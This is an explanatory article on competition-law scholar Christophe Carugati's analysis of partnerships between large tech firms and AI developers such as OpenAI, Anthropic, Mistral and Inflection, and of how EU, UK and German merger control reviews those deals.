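# Christophe Carugati on Big Tech–AI lab partnerships and merger control

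## Carugati, the deals and the steps of merger review

Christophe Carugati is a competition-law scholar and consultant who writes on how authorities should treat large technology companies. Since 2023 some of his work has covered AI partnerships, in which a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google gives an AI developer money or computing power in return for shares, access to the developer's models, cloud business or a mix of these. Such deals fit poorly into merger control, the rules under which an authority reviews a merger or acquisition and may block it or attach conditions, because legislators wrote those rules mainly for takeovers. In an AI partnership the developer usually keeps its own management and most of its owners, yet it may depend on its partner for the computing power its product requires. Carugati argues that EU merger rules can miss this kind of influence. He has also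 urged authorities to gather evidence before they act.

Carugati has a doctorate in law and economics from Paris II University, on big data and competition law. He was a senior policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a US technology think tank, and then an affiliate fellow at Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, until December 2023, according to Bruegel's profile, *Christophe Carugati*. He has also taught competition law at Lille University. He founded Digital Competition, which CEPA's profile, *Christophe Carugati*, describes as a research and advisory firm based in Brussels. The firm writes for government agencies, technology companies and law firms, and technology companies have a stake in how far merger control reaches. CEPA's profile doesn't name any of the firm's clients, and neither does *Christophe Carugati*, the profile from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation.

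Carugati sets out his view of the deals in three texts. In the Bruegel working paper *The competitive relationship between cloud computing and generative AI*, Carugati (2023) described how cloud companies and AI developers depend on each other. He argued that the EU definition of a merger leaves out partnerships that give influence without control, but doubted that the benefits of a wider definition would outweigh its drawbacks. In *The Generative AI Challenges for Competition Authorities*, published in the economics journal Intereconomics in early 2024, he advised authorities to study these markets first, and to use formal powers or seek new ones only where the studies reveal a gap. In the Digital Competition Outlook, a 12-page forecast published on 20 August 2025, he expected partnerships to shape the debate on merger rules, although authorities had so far found no harm to competition in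 them, according to a summary by the trade publication PPC Land (2025).

### What the two sides exchange

Training a large model takes a great deal of computing for several weeks. After release, the need for computing rises and falls with the number of users. Carugati reasons that a developer can follow these swings by renting from a cloud company instead of building data centres, whose fixed costs it would carry even when demand is low. Chips were also scarce when he wrote. He put Nvidia's share of the market at an estimated 88% in 2022 and noted press reports of a shortage in September 2023. Smaller cloud companies, such as the French provider Scaleway, also have AI partners, but he doubted that they could match the investment of Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a global scale.

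The cloud company gains the developer as a customer and, in effect, the businesses that use the developer's models. It may also build the models into its own products, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's in Office, the Edge browser, the Bing search engine and Windows. Carugati also saw partnerships as attractive because they can take a large company into a new market without it having to buy a firm or hire people to build the technology.

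Carugati divides partnerships by whether they are exclusive. Microsoft and OpenAI had an exclusive one, under which OpenAI's models ran only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Amazon and Google each had a non-exclusive one with Anthropic, so Anthropic could run its models on both clouds and both companies could host other developers. In his account, exclusivity makes commercial sense because it gives the cloud company a reason to build for one partner's needs, and Microsoft did build a supercomputer specifically to train OpenAI's models. But exclusivity also makes it hard for the developer and its customers to move to another cloud. He concluded that non-exclusive deals raise fewer competition concerns.

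The distinction is about hosting and indicates little about the amount invested or the number of shares. Amazon committed $4 billion to Anthropic without exclusivity, in two instalments listed in ITPro's *CMA probe into big tech AI deals sparks concerns over industry confidence*. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was larger. Carugati put it at more than $11 billion in December 2023, and Fortune's *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024) put it at $13 billion the following June.

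Two more deals followed his Bruegel paper. In February 2024 Microsoft invested a far smaller sum in Mistral, a French developer then less than a year old, as Fortune (2024) reported. Mistral would offer its commercial model through Azure, according to PYMNTS's *EU: Microsoft-Mistral Deal Needs Further Investigation*, and the two companies planned to train models together for purposes such as the European public sector. ITIF, a think tank that opposed intervention, emphasized the joint training plan in its *Comments to the Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Microsoft-Mistral AI Partnership* (2024), arguing that a company of Mistral's size might lack the resources to enter such markets quickly without a partner.

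Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection, a month later, was instead an acqui-hire, in which the buyer hires most of a start-up's key staff, often with a licence to its technology, rather than buying the company. Microsoft hired two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the staff, and paid for a licence. Inflection used the money to pay off its remaining investors. GZERO Media's *An inflection point for Microsoft* called this about as close to an acquisition as a company can come without making one.

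The original terms of the five deals were these:

| Deal | Start | Money | Other terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | July 2019 | Over $11bn by December 2023; $13bn by June 2024 | Azure as exclusive cloud provider; Microsoft uses the models in its own products | Carugati; Fortune |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2023 | $1.25bn, then $2.75bn in March 2024 | Purchases of computing; non-exclusive hosting | ITPro; Carugati |
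| Google–Anthropic | October 2023 | $2bn | Non-exclusive hosting on Google Cloud | Carugati |
| Microsoft–Mistral | February 2024 | €15m | Mistral's commercial model on Azure; joint training of models | Fortune; PYMNTS; ITIF |
| Microsoft–Inflection | March 2024 | $650m for a licence | Microsoft hires founders and most staff | GZERO Media |

These are a few of many such deals. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving the same group of firms, and spoke of an "interconnected web".

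### The three questions of merger review

An authority that looks at one of these deals under merger control has to answer three questions, and the order matters.

The first step is to decide whether the deal is a merger at all. EU law uses the term "concentration" for a lasting change in who controls a business. A contract to rent servers is not normally a concentration, however large the bill, and neither is a small shareholding that carries no say in how the company is run. Most of the argument over AI partnerships is about whether they are concentrations.

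If the deal is a merger, the authority checks whether it meets the turnover, deal value or market share threshold that the law sets for review. Thresholds spare companies and officials the work of reviewing minor transactions. However, an EU member state may in some circumstances ask the European Commission to review a deal below the EU thresholds (an Article 22 referral), and some national authorities have call-in powers that let them demand review of deals below their ordinary thresholds.

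The authority assesses harm to competition only after that. In the EU, the legal standard is whether the deal would "significantly impede effective competition", and in the UK, whether it may be expected to bring a "substantial lessening of competition". At this step the authority looks at markets, and might ask whether rival developers could still get computing power on fair terms or whether business customers would lose a choice of cloud provider.

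UK law combines the first two questions in the term "relevant merger situation", which requires both a sufficient degree of influence and a deal that reaches a UK threshold. When the CMA invited comments on the Mistral deal, it asked whether the partnership had created such a situation and, if so, whether competition in the UK would suffer (*Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry*, 2024). In a Commission speech that IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted, the speaker separated the two questions, asking whether the partnership gives control and, if it does, whether the Commission or a national authority can review it. The speaker added that an investment does not amount to a structural change in the market so long as the developer stays independent and may choose other partners. On that view, Carugati's distinction between exclusive and non-exclusive deals matters from the start of a review.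 A developer that has committed to one cloud has given up some of the freedom that the speaker treated as a sign of independence, although exclusivity alone does not prove control.

A "no" to the first or second question ends the review before the third. Press reports that an authority has "cleared" a partnership can therefore mislead, because a case closed on jurisdiction contains no finding that the deal is harmless. The Commission stopped at the first question with Microsoft–OpenAI because it concluded that Microsoft had not gained control, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*. Germany's authority, the Bundeskartellamt, answered yes to the first question about the same deal and stopped at the second, according to Carugati. The CMA reached the third question with Microsoft–Inflection and cleared the deal on the merits,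 according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*.

The first two answers determine whether merger control applies. If it does, the authority can generally act before the harm occurs. It can block the deal, make the parties sell assets, or impose conditions on their conduct, such as a duty to keep services compatible with those of rivals. If merger control does not apply, the authority must rely on antitrust rules, which ban restrictive agreements and abuse of a dominant position. Under these rules, it generally has to wait for the conduct and then prove that it was unlawful.

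### Decisive, material and competitively significant influence

The first question in merger review is whether a deal counts as a merger. The EU, the UK and Germany use different tests to decide this, so the same partnership can be a merger in the UK or Germany but not under EU law.

**European Union.** Article 3 of the EU Merger Regulation (EUMR), Regulation 139/2004, defines control as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, which means the power to determine strategic decisions such as its budget, business plan and choice of senior managers. This power can come from shares, other rights or contracts, so a minority shareholder may have it. A right to veto strategic decisions can be enough, because the other owners then cannot make them without the holder's agreement. When the Commission began to look at Microsoft–Mistral, the competition lawyer Alex Haffner told The Next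 Web (2024) that the rules "only bite" when one party acquires decisive influence, and he thought the case would depend on the extent of Microsoft's minority interest.

**United Kingdom.** The test under the Enterprise Act 2002 is whether two enterprises have "ceased to be distinct". This can happen at three levels of control: ownership of a controlling interest, control in practice, and material influence. Material influence is the lowest level and requires only the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, not to determine it. A shareholder with more than a quarter of the votes can usually block special resolutions in a UK company, and the CMA generally treats that as sufficient. With a smaller stake, it looks at the rest of the relationship, including board seats and commercial ties. Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* observes that the CMA can therefore examine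 deals that would count as non-controlling minority stakes in EU terms. The CMA closed the Mistral case because Microsoft had not acquired material influence, as Fortune (2024) reported.

German law treats the purchase of a 25% stake as a merger in itself. It also covers any other link, including a smaller stake, that gives one company a competitively significant influence over another. This influence can fall short of control, but it must matter to competition, for example because the company would take its partner's interests into account when it decides what to sell and to whom. Carugati proposed this German test as a model for the EU. He calls it "material competitive influence" in English, which sounds close to the name of the separate UK test. Other member states also review deals that fall below the EU standard; Skadden's *AI Under the Antitrust Lens* (2026) mentions Austria.

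A hypothetical case shows where the tests differ. Larch is a start-up that builds language models. Its founders hold 60% of the votes, a group of investment funds holds 20%, and a cloud company called Nimbus buys the other 20%. Decisions need a simple majority.

Suppose first that Nimbus gets only shares. It votes once a year, and the founders can always outvote it. The deal is unlikely to meet any of the three tests.

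Suppose the deal also includes terms of the kind found in AI partnerships. Nimbus takes one of five board seats, sees Larch's product plans early and supplies all of Larch's computing under a contract that runs for several years. The founders can still outvote Nimbus on every decision, so the Commission would probably find no decisive influence. But Larch's board may well drop a plan to sell through a rival cloud once it learns that Nimbus dislikes the idea. With evidence of that, the CMA could find material influence and the Bundeskartellamt could find competitively significant influence. Carugati describes this gap, in which a cloud company has real influence over a developer's decisions through a deal that the EUMR does not cover.

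Finally, if a shareholders' agreement requires Larch to get Nimbus's consent for its annual budget, its business plan and its choice of chief executive, Nimbus can block any strategy it opposes. This gives Nimbus decisive influence, so the deal is a merger under all three laws.

Nimbus owned 20% in every version, but the agreements accompanying the shares changed. The sums in the table of deals therefore don't establish whether any of the five was a merger. Carugati acknowledged this difficulty in 2023, writing that the full contracts are confidential and that an outside researcher cannot say for certain whether a given partnership confers control.

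## When does a partnership give control over an AI developer?

In December 2023 Carugati argued that the EU definition of a merger was too narrow for AI partnerships, because a cloud company can influence an AI developer, and so affect competition, without gaining the lasting control that the EU Merger Regulation requires for a review. He cited the Bundeskartellamt's finding, published a month earlier, that Microsoft had competitively significant influence over OpenAI. Because some partnerships run for years and involve billions of dollars, he thought this influence could have a lasting effect on the market, for instance by helping the largest cloud companies to entrench themselves or enter neighbouring businesses.

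Carugati proposed extending the definition of a concentration to deals that meet the German test, but he did not draft new wording for Article 3. The wider definition would allow the Commission to intervene before a cloud company could tie its partner's models to its own software.

In the summary, he writes that the Commission should change the definition, but he qualifies this in the detailed recommendations, writing that it should do so "if it wants to review these partnerships" and giving reasons why it might not want to. The change would require amending the EUMR, which he considers unlikely in the short or medium term. It would also apply to every industry, so the Commission and many companies would bear the cost of reviewing harmless deals to catch a few harmful ones. He ends by advising the Commission to rely on existing antitrust rules and regulations.

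### Microsoft and OpenAI under the three tests

The Bundeskartellamt (2023) reached its decision on Microsoft–OpenAI on 23 September 2023 and published a summary on 15 November. In its press release, *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, it said Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI in 2019, when it invested $1 billion and got access to OpenAI's technology, or at the latest in 2021, when the companies deepened the partnership. According to Carugati, the authority relied on the size and length of the investment and on Microsoft's exclusive use of OpenAI's technology in its own services. The partnership was therefore a merger under German law.

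The partnership still escaped review because the German threshold based on deal value applies only if the target has substantial activities in Germany, and OpenAI's were not substantial until 2023. The Bundeskartellamt then looked at how the terms had changed, because a stronger link between two companies can count as a new merger. Microsoft had made another multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, but the authority saw no basis for assuming that the link had deepened.

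Two days after the German summary appeared, events at OpenAI gave the other authorities a reason to look at its partnership with Microsoft. On 17 November the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft announced on 19 November that it had hired him. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft said it would hire anyone who came. On 21 November OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board. In December Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, a right it gave up the following July.

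The Commission announced in January 2024 that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment under the EUMR (*Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds*). Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in a June speech reposted by IEU Monitoring that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. She named the January 2023 investment, Altman's dismissal and return, and the observer seat as the events behind the inquiry. In a policy brief that September, the European Commission (2024) called the conclusion preliminary and said it was keeping the partnership under close scrutiny. Neither the speech nor the brief explains why the facts fell short of control, so it is hard to tell how close Microsoft came to the EU standard.

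The CMA published its reasons at length in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), after an inquiry that ran from December 2023 to March 2025. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to exercise material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had to decide whether that influence had since increased to control in practice.

Microsoft had few formal rights over how OpenAI was run. It was the largest investor, with more than $13 billion, but its vetoes were mostly the kind that protect a financial investor. The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but Microsoft never used that right, and the 2023 agreements removed it.

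Computing power and intellectual property gave Microsoft more leverage. OpenAI had to buy its computing from Microsoft as its needs grew quickly, and Microsoft held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. The CMA concluded from internal documents that Microsoft used its position to align OpenAI's plans with its own. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA did not publicly establish that Microsoft had stopped it, since much of the surrounding text is confidential.

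Other evidence suggested that OpenAI was independent. It decided which models to develop, made a deal with Apple and raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, mostly from outside investors. In January 2025 Microsoft also gave up part of its exclusivity, which allowed OpenAI to obtain computing capacity elsewhere for research and training, including through Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over new capacity and remained the only host for OpenAI's API, the service through which other businesses build on OpenAI's models.

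The CMA treated the events of November 2023 as evidence that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, but not control. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before the public did. Its offer to hire him and his colleagues put pressure on the board, and the CMA accepted that he might not have returned without it. But staff and executives had organised the petition for his return themselves, and Microsoft's part in choosing the new board was indirect and not decisive. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

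The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence but not control. This is close to the gap Carugati described in 2023. However, the CMA assessed the partnership as it stood in March 2025 and gave particular weight to the recent loosening of the computing terms, so its decision does not settle whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI in late 2023, when those terms were stricter.

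### When influence began years earlier

UK law has a lower test than EU law, and Microsoft met it in 2019 by acquiring material influence over OpenAI. But the CMA could not review the deal because the deadline had passed. It must normally refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation within four months of its completion or of the date the important facts became known. The CMA had not thought the investment worth investigating in 2019, because the AI industry was young and OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK.

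A second opportunity passed in February 2023, when Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new $10 billion investment. The CMA took no action because Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new agreements did not change that. By the time ChatGPT had made OpenAI important, the CMA could intervene only if Microsoft gained a higher level of control.

The Bundeskartellamt faced a similar difficulty in Germany. Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI before OpenAI had substantial activities there, and once OpenAI had them, the authority could not find that Microsoft's influence had grown.

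This weakens the case for Carugati's amendment as a response to the partnership that inspired it. If the EU had adopted the German definition before 2019, Microsoft's first investment might have been a concentration, but OpenAI had almost no sales and would have fallen far below the EU turnover thresholds. Adopting the definition today would not turn Microsoft's existing influence into a new merger. A wider definition is most useful for deals made after it takes effect, with developers that are already large enough to meet a threshold. To cover other deals, legislators would also have to change the thresholds or let authorities review an old deal once the developer has become important.

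### Mistral and Anthropic

The CMA's two other decisions involve much weaker links. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA found that Microsoft's €15 million investment would give it less than 1% of Mistral. The investment was in convertible bonds, a loan that would turn into shares at a later funding round. Microsoft had no board seat or special veto, and joint research was only a possibility. Mistral bought most of its computing elsewhere and distributed its models through Amazon and Snowflake as well as Azure.

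The CMA also said that a contract for computing or distribution might give a supplier material influence without any significant shareholding, but only if the developer depended on the supplier so heavily that the supplier could affect its commercial policy. Exclusivity and limits on how the developer could sell its technology would be relevant. This fits Carugati's distinction between exclusive and non-exclusive partnerships.

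In November 2024 the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic either. Google had no board seat, and it held non-voting shares and debt that could convert only into more non-voting shares. Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider. According to *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google had a right to consult with Anthropic's management and advise it on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests. Exclusivity is evidence of dependence, but the CMA added that a non-exclusive supplier can still have material influence.

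Google's consultation right came from a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of it only in April 2024, during its separate inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. This supports Carugati's warning that outsiders cannot judge control while the contracts are confidential. The OpenAI inquiry also supports it. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft could not exercise even material influence, though Microsoft later accepted that it could. OpenAI later described means of influence Microsoft had over five critical inputs, but the CMA removed the details from the published decision.

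Carugati's paper predates these UK decisions and the Mistral deal, so it doesn't assess them. A spokesperson said in early 2024 that the Commission had received the Mistral agreement and would analyse it, as reported in ITPro's *Microsoft's Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned*. On the facts the CMA published, a finding of control under the EUMR would have been very hard to justify, because Microsoft could not materially affect Mistral's policy, let alone determine it.

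### Changes since the decisions

Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral have changed since the authorities examined them. When the CMA closed the OpenAI case, OpenAI was planning to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The CMA noted that the size of Microsoft's future stake was uncertain. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

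A stake above 25% does not by itself settle the question under the German and UK rules, because Microsoft already had influence that met both tests. In Germany, the Bundeskartellamt would have to decide whether the new terms strengthened the existing link. In the UK, the stake would matter only if it helped give Microsoft control in practice, and the looser computing terms are evidence against that.

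Microsoft and Mistral announced a much larger agreement in July 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Microsoft would help pay for Mistral's growing stock of chips in Europe without taking new shares. She interpreted this structure as a careful response to Brussels. In their joint release, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) said Microsoft had committed to use part of Mistral's computing capacity. Microsoft is therefore buying computing from Mistral, whereas in 2024 it was the supplier. The companies did not disclose the deal's value or the amount of computing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*.

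Without new shares, Microsoft is less likely to have control under EU law, but it could still have material influence under UK law. The CMA treats customer relationships and financial dependence as possible sources of material influence. If Microsoft's payments covered a large share of the cost of Mistral's data centres, Mistral might hesitate to adopt a strategy that Microsoft disliked. The CMA's 2024 finding was based on a small bond investment and a modest computing contract, so it would be a poor guide to the new arrangement.

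The authorities' decisions all predate these changes. The CMA limited each of its three findings to the partnership "in its current form", and the Bundeskartellamt said it would have to re-examine Microsoft–OpenAI if Microsoft's influence increased. Either authority could therefore review a partnership again on new facts without contradicting itself.

### Would a wider EU definition help?

Microsoft responds to such proposals by arguing that investments and partnerships are not mergers. After the Mistral decision, a spokesperson welcomed the finding that Microsoft's "fractional investment" did not qualify as a merger, as quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft's partnership with AI startup Mistral avoids probe by UK's CMA*. The argument is convincing for Mistral in 2024 but weaker as a general rule. Microsoft had neither a majority stake nor a board seat at OpenAI, yet the CMA still found a high level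 of influence, which came largely from computing and licensing terms.

Uncertainty is a more serious objection. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* called the CMA's dependency test so vague that it could cast suspicion on almost any investment by a large technology company in an AI developer, and warned that it might discourage such investment. The CMA asked Microsoft for information three days after the Mistral partnership was announced and reached its decision eleven weeks later. The formal inquiry lasted only from 16 to 17 May, according to the CMA's case timetable, but the companies had already had to answer questions about a stake of less than 1%. Carugati expected a wider EU definition to impose this kind of burden on companies in every industry.

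Civil society groups have called for wider merger rules, and they can cite the OpenAI case as a good example of commercially important influence that falls short of control. The case is less useful as evidence of harm, because the CMA closed it on jurisdictional grounds without assessing the effect on competition. Vestager considered AI partnerships generally good for competition, although she worried that exclusivity could entrench strong companies. The Commission was already asking about Microsoft's exclusivity clauses under the antitrust rules when it closed the merger question.

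The EU has not adopted Carugati's amendment. Article 3 of the EUMR still requires control, and only legislation can change that. The EUMR is a Council regulation based partly on a treaty article that requires the member states' governments to agree unanimously. This helps explain why Carugati expected no early change.

The Commission has published draft merger guidelines. In Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, lawyers at Slaughter and May describe them as giving a central place to efficiencies, the benefits that companies say a merger will bring, such as lower costs or more innovation. Such guidelines explain how the Commission will assess a deal's effect on competition once it has jurisdiction. They could make it easier to defend an AI partnership that counts as a concentration, but a partnership that doesn't give control would still not be a concentration.

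The Commission has somewhat more room to act through its 2008 Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice, which explains how it interprets control. Under the notice, economic dependence can already amount to control in exceptional cases, for example where a very important long-term supply contract is combined with structural links between the companies. The Commission could revise the notice to explain how this applies to a developer that relies on one investor for most of its computing. Companies would then know more clearly which AI partnerships they need to notify, though the kind of influence covered by German law would remain outside the EUMR.

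## Hiring a start-up's staff, and deals below the thresholds

A deal that clearly counts as a merger can still escape review if it falls below the thresholds. According to PPC Land, Carugati wrote in his Digital Competition Outlook of August 2025 that digital mergers and AI partnerships often fall below them. Authorities had reviewed some acqui-hires and found none harmful, but he was concerned that such deals could eliminate potential rivals or make it harder for other AI companies to attract skilled developers. He expected regulators to examine acqui-hires more closely as they grew in size and number.

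Becker, Bien and Doganoglu (2025), in *Microsoft/Inflection*, describe a related harm to the developers themselves. People who move to a large company usually get a raise. But if their old employer was one of the few that competed for their skills, the new one has less reason to improve their pay and conditions later.

Carugati (2025) named Microsoft–Inflection in *Digital Competition's Submission to the Commission Public Consultation*, a month after the Outlook. He described how the Commission tried and failed to review the deal, but did not say whether the deal harmed competition. He wrote the submission without outside funding and disclosed that his firm's clients include Amazon.

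### The threshold figures

| Law | First test | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Combined worldwide turnover above €5bn, and EU turnover above €250m for each of at least two companies | Combined worldwide turnover above €2.5bn; EU turnover above €100m for each of at least two companies; and, in each of three member states, combined turnover above €100m with at least two companies above €25m each |
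| Germany | Combined worldwide turnover above €500m, with one company above €50m in Germany and another above €17.5m | Combined worldwide turnover above €500m, with one company above €50m in Germany; deal value above €400m; target has substantial operations in Germany |
| UK, until the end of 2024 | Target's UK turnover above £70m | The companies together supply or buy at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, and the deal adds to that share |
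| UK, since January 2025 | Target's UK turnover above £100m | The 25% test, if one company has UK turnover above £10m; or one company has a 33% share and UK turnover above £350m, and the other has a link to the UK |

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are so large that whether a deal meets the EU merger thresholds depends on the AI developer's sales, which must exceed €100 million in the EU even under the easier test. The German deal-value test and the UK share-of-supply test can apply even if the developer sells very little.

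In September 2024 the CMA closed the Amazon–Anthropic case because the deal fell below the UK merger thresholds. It found that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and that the two companies' combined share of supply was below 25%. It therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

The 33% test might produce a different result today because it does not require the two companies to supply the same goods or services. Amazon's UK turnover is far above £350 million, and its share of cloud services is large. If that share reached a third, a similar investment could meet the threshold, although the CMA would still have to show material influence.

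### Why hiring Inflection's staff counted as a merger

Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million, mostly for the licence. About $30 million was for Inflection to waive any legal rights over the hiring, according to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. Inflection had about 70 employees and a valuation of $4 billion. Its investors got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times what they put in, according to Haekens (2026) in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*.

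Microsoft responded to the CMA's inquiry by saying that hiring talent promotes competition and should not be treated as a merger. The law firm Bird & Bird presumes that Microsoft saw the arrangements as a transfer of staff and intellectual property rights rather than the purchase of a company. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's workforce at once and gained the right to use the technology they had built. Companies often recruit from each other, but a company that loses a few engineers can usually replace them and carry on. Inflection still exists, though it announced that it would turn to a different business, an "AI studio".

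Buying assets rather than shares can count as a merger if the seller's market position goes with them. Becker and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to employees: hiring a group of them can count as a merger if the group has a distinct market position that can move to the new employer. They cite a German case in which the ticketing company CTS Eventim recruited agents from a competitor, Four Artists. The artists those agents represented became CTS Eventim's customers, whereas Inflection's developers brought know-how instead of clients.

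All three authorities treated the Inflection deal as a merger. In its statement of 18 September 2024, reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission called the agreements a structural change in the market and therefore a concentration under Article 3 of the EUMR, partly because Inflection had changed its business. The Bundeskartellamt examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders and concluded that they amounted to a de facto takeover (*Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, 2024). The EU definition of a merger, which Carugati considers too narrow for partnerships, therefore covered this acqui-hire.

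### Three authorities, one assessment of harm

Only the CMA went on to assess the effect on competition. It invited comments in April 2024, opened a formal inquiry on 16 July and cleared the deal on 4 September, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). It did not consider Inflection a strong competitor, because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK chatbot use.

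The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, had been more worried. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, it feared that Microsoft had removed an innovative new entrant whose user base had grown quickly, and that consumers and businesses would have fewer chatbots to choose from. But its chairman, Martijn Snoep, said it remained to be seen whether the deal had any negative consequences in the Netherlands, and the ACM had wanted an investigation to find out. The CMA's clearance is better evidence on harm because it followed an investigation, but it covers only the UK.

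Inflection's turnover was too low for an ordinary EU review, and nobody had notified the deal in any member state. The Commission could review it only through an Article 22 referral. Seven member states asked for one, and in July 2024 the Commission considered that the deal met all the criteria.

On 3 September 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled in the Illumina case that Article 22 does not allow member states to refer deals they have no power to review themselves. Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, had bought Grail, a developer of cancer tests that had no sales in the EU. The Commission reviewed the purchase under its 2021 guidance, which encouraged such referrals. The judges also said the Commission may not encourage national authorities to make them, as Foo reported for Reuters.

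The Inflection requests depended on the practice that the court had rejected. The ACM, for example, could not review the deal because it fell below the Dutch turnover thresholds and the ACM had no call-in power. All seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission announced on 18 September that it would take no decision. The Commission had already found that the deal was a concentration, but after the judgment it had no power to go further.

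The Bundeskartellamt then had to decide whether it could review the deal itself. Microsoft had paid more than €400 million, but Inflection lacked substantial operations in Germany because Pi had too few users there, so the authority closed the case on 29 November 2024. Its president, Andreas Mundt, still said the case showed that German law can cover acqui-hires, since the deal-value threshold allows the authority to review and even prohibit them.

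Officials at the German economics ministry have discussed counting users a start-up is very likely to gain, a proposal Becker and colleagues support. This would help with young AI companies, whose products can spread quickly, but the authority would have to predict their growth. In an acqui-hire, it would also have to estimate how the start-up would have developed if its staff had stayed.

Even if an authority has jurisdiction, it is unclear what it could do about a harmful acqui-hire. Blocking one would prevent people from taking a better job, which Becker and his co-authors consider a potentially serious interference with employees' freedom to choose an employer. They suggest, among other remedies, that Microsoft could have lent some of the new staff to a competitor for a fee until that competitor became a viable rival. They also discuss licences to technology that the staff develop later.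 These ideas are untested, and lending staff would work only if the employees agreed to work for someone else.

### Reporting deals under the Digital Markets Act

The Illumina judgment also weakened a system that Carugati had expected to bring more digital mergers before the Commission. Under Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), large platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" must tell it about every planned merger in the digital sector, even those below the thresholds. The Commission passes the information to the member states, which can then ask for a referral.

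Carugati welcomed this arrangement in Bruegel's *Which mergers should the European Commission review under the Digital Markets Act?* (2022). He counted 1,149 acquisitions by likely gatekeepers between 1987 and July 2022, of which the Commission had reviewed only 21. He took this as a sign that some harmful deals had escaped review, but he also expected political pressure to lead to too many referrals of harmless ones. He therefore asked for guidance that would direct referrals to three kinds of target: companies whose users overlap with the buyer's, leaders in an important future market, and providers of services that the DMA regulates. Inflection would plausibly have met the first criterion, since Microsoft also offered a chatbot.

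By 2025 Carugati was less confident about the arrangement. He found that gatekeepers were reporting their deals as required, but the judgment had limited how authorities could use the reports. He put the number of reported acquisitions between September 2023 and July 2025 at 25, although the list annexed to his submission contains 28. The list includes Inflection, so Microsoft reported the deal as an acquisition even though it said the deal should not be treated as a merger. Only Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard had gone through an EU merger review, and that review had begun before the reporting duty applied.

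Carugati recommended that the Commission first ask national authorities why they had not referred the other deals, and publish their answers. This would take little effort and could show which deals no authority had the power to review and which had simply raised no concerns. He opposed making gatekeepers seek approval for every acquisition, citing evidence that most of their acquisitions had raised no substantive competition problem. Authorities never investigated most of those deals, which weakens that evidence.

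Article 14 of the DMA uses the EUMR's definition of a concentration, so a gatekeeper does not have to report an AI partnership that gives it influence without control. The French competition authority has recommended also requiring gatekeepers to disclose minority investments in the target's sector on the reporting form. Carugati considers this legally feasible, since the Commission can change the form without an amendment to the DMA. This change would reveal some partnerships, but only when the gatekeeper was also buying a company in that sector.

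### Would a wider definition have been enough?

Carugati's 2023 proposal to include influence short of control would not on its own have brought any of the five deals before the Commission under the ordinary turnover thresholds.

The Inflection deal already met the existing definition of a concentration and fell short only on turnover. OpenAI had almost no sales when Microsoft gained influence over it. Amazon and Google made their first large investments in Anthropic in 2023, the year it began to sell its Claude models widely. The thresholds normally use turnover from the previous financial year. Mistral was less than a year old when Microsoft invested.

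A deal-value threshold like Germany's would have come closer to covering these deals. Each of them except Mistral involved more than €400 million at some stage, but an EU version would probably also require activity in the EU. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, would not have met that condition. The Inflection deal might have met it, since the Commission could have counted Pi's users across the whole EU instead of in one country.

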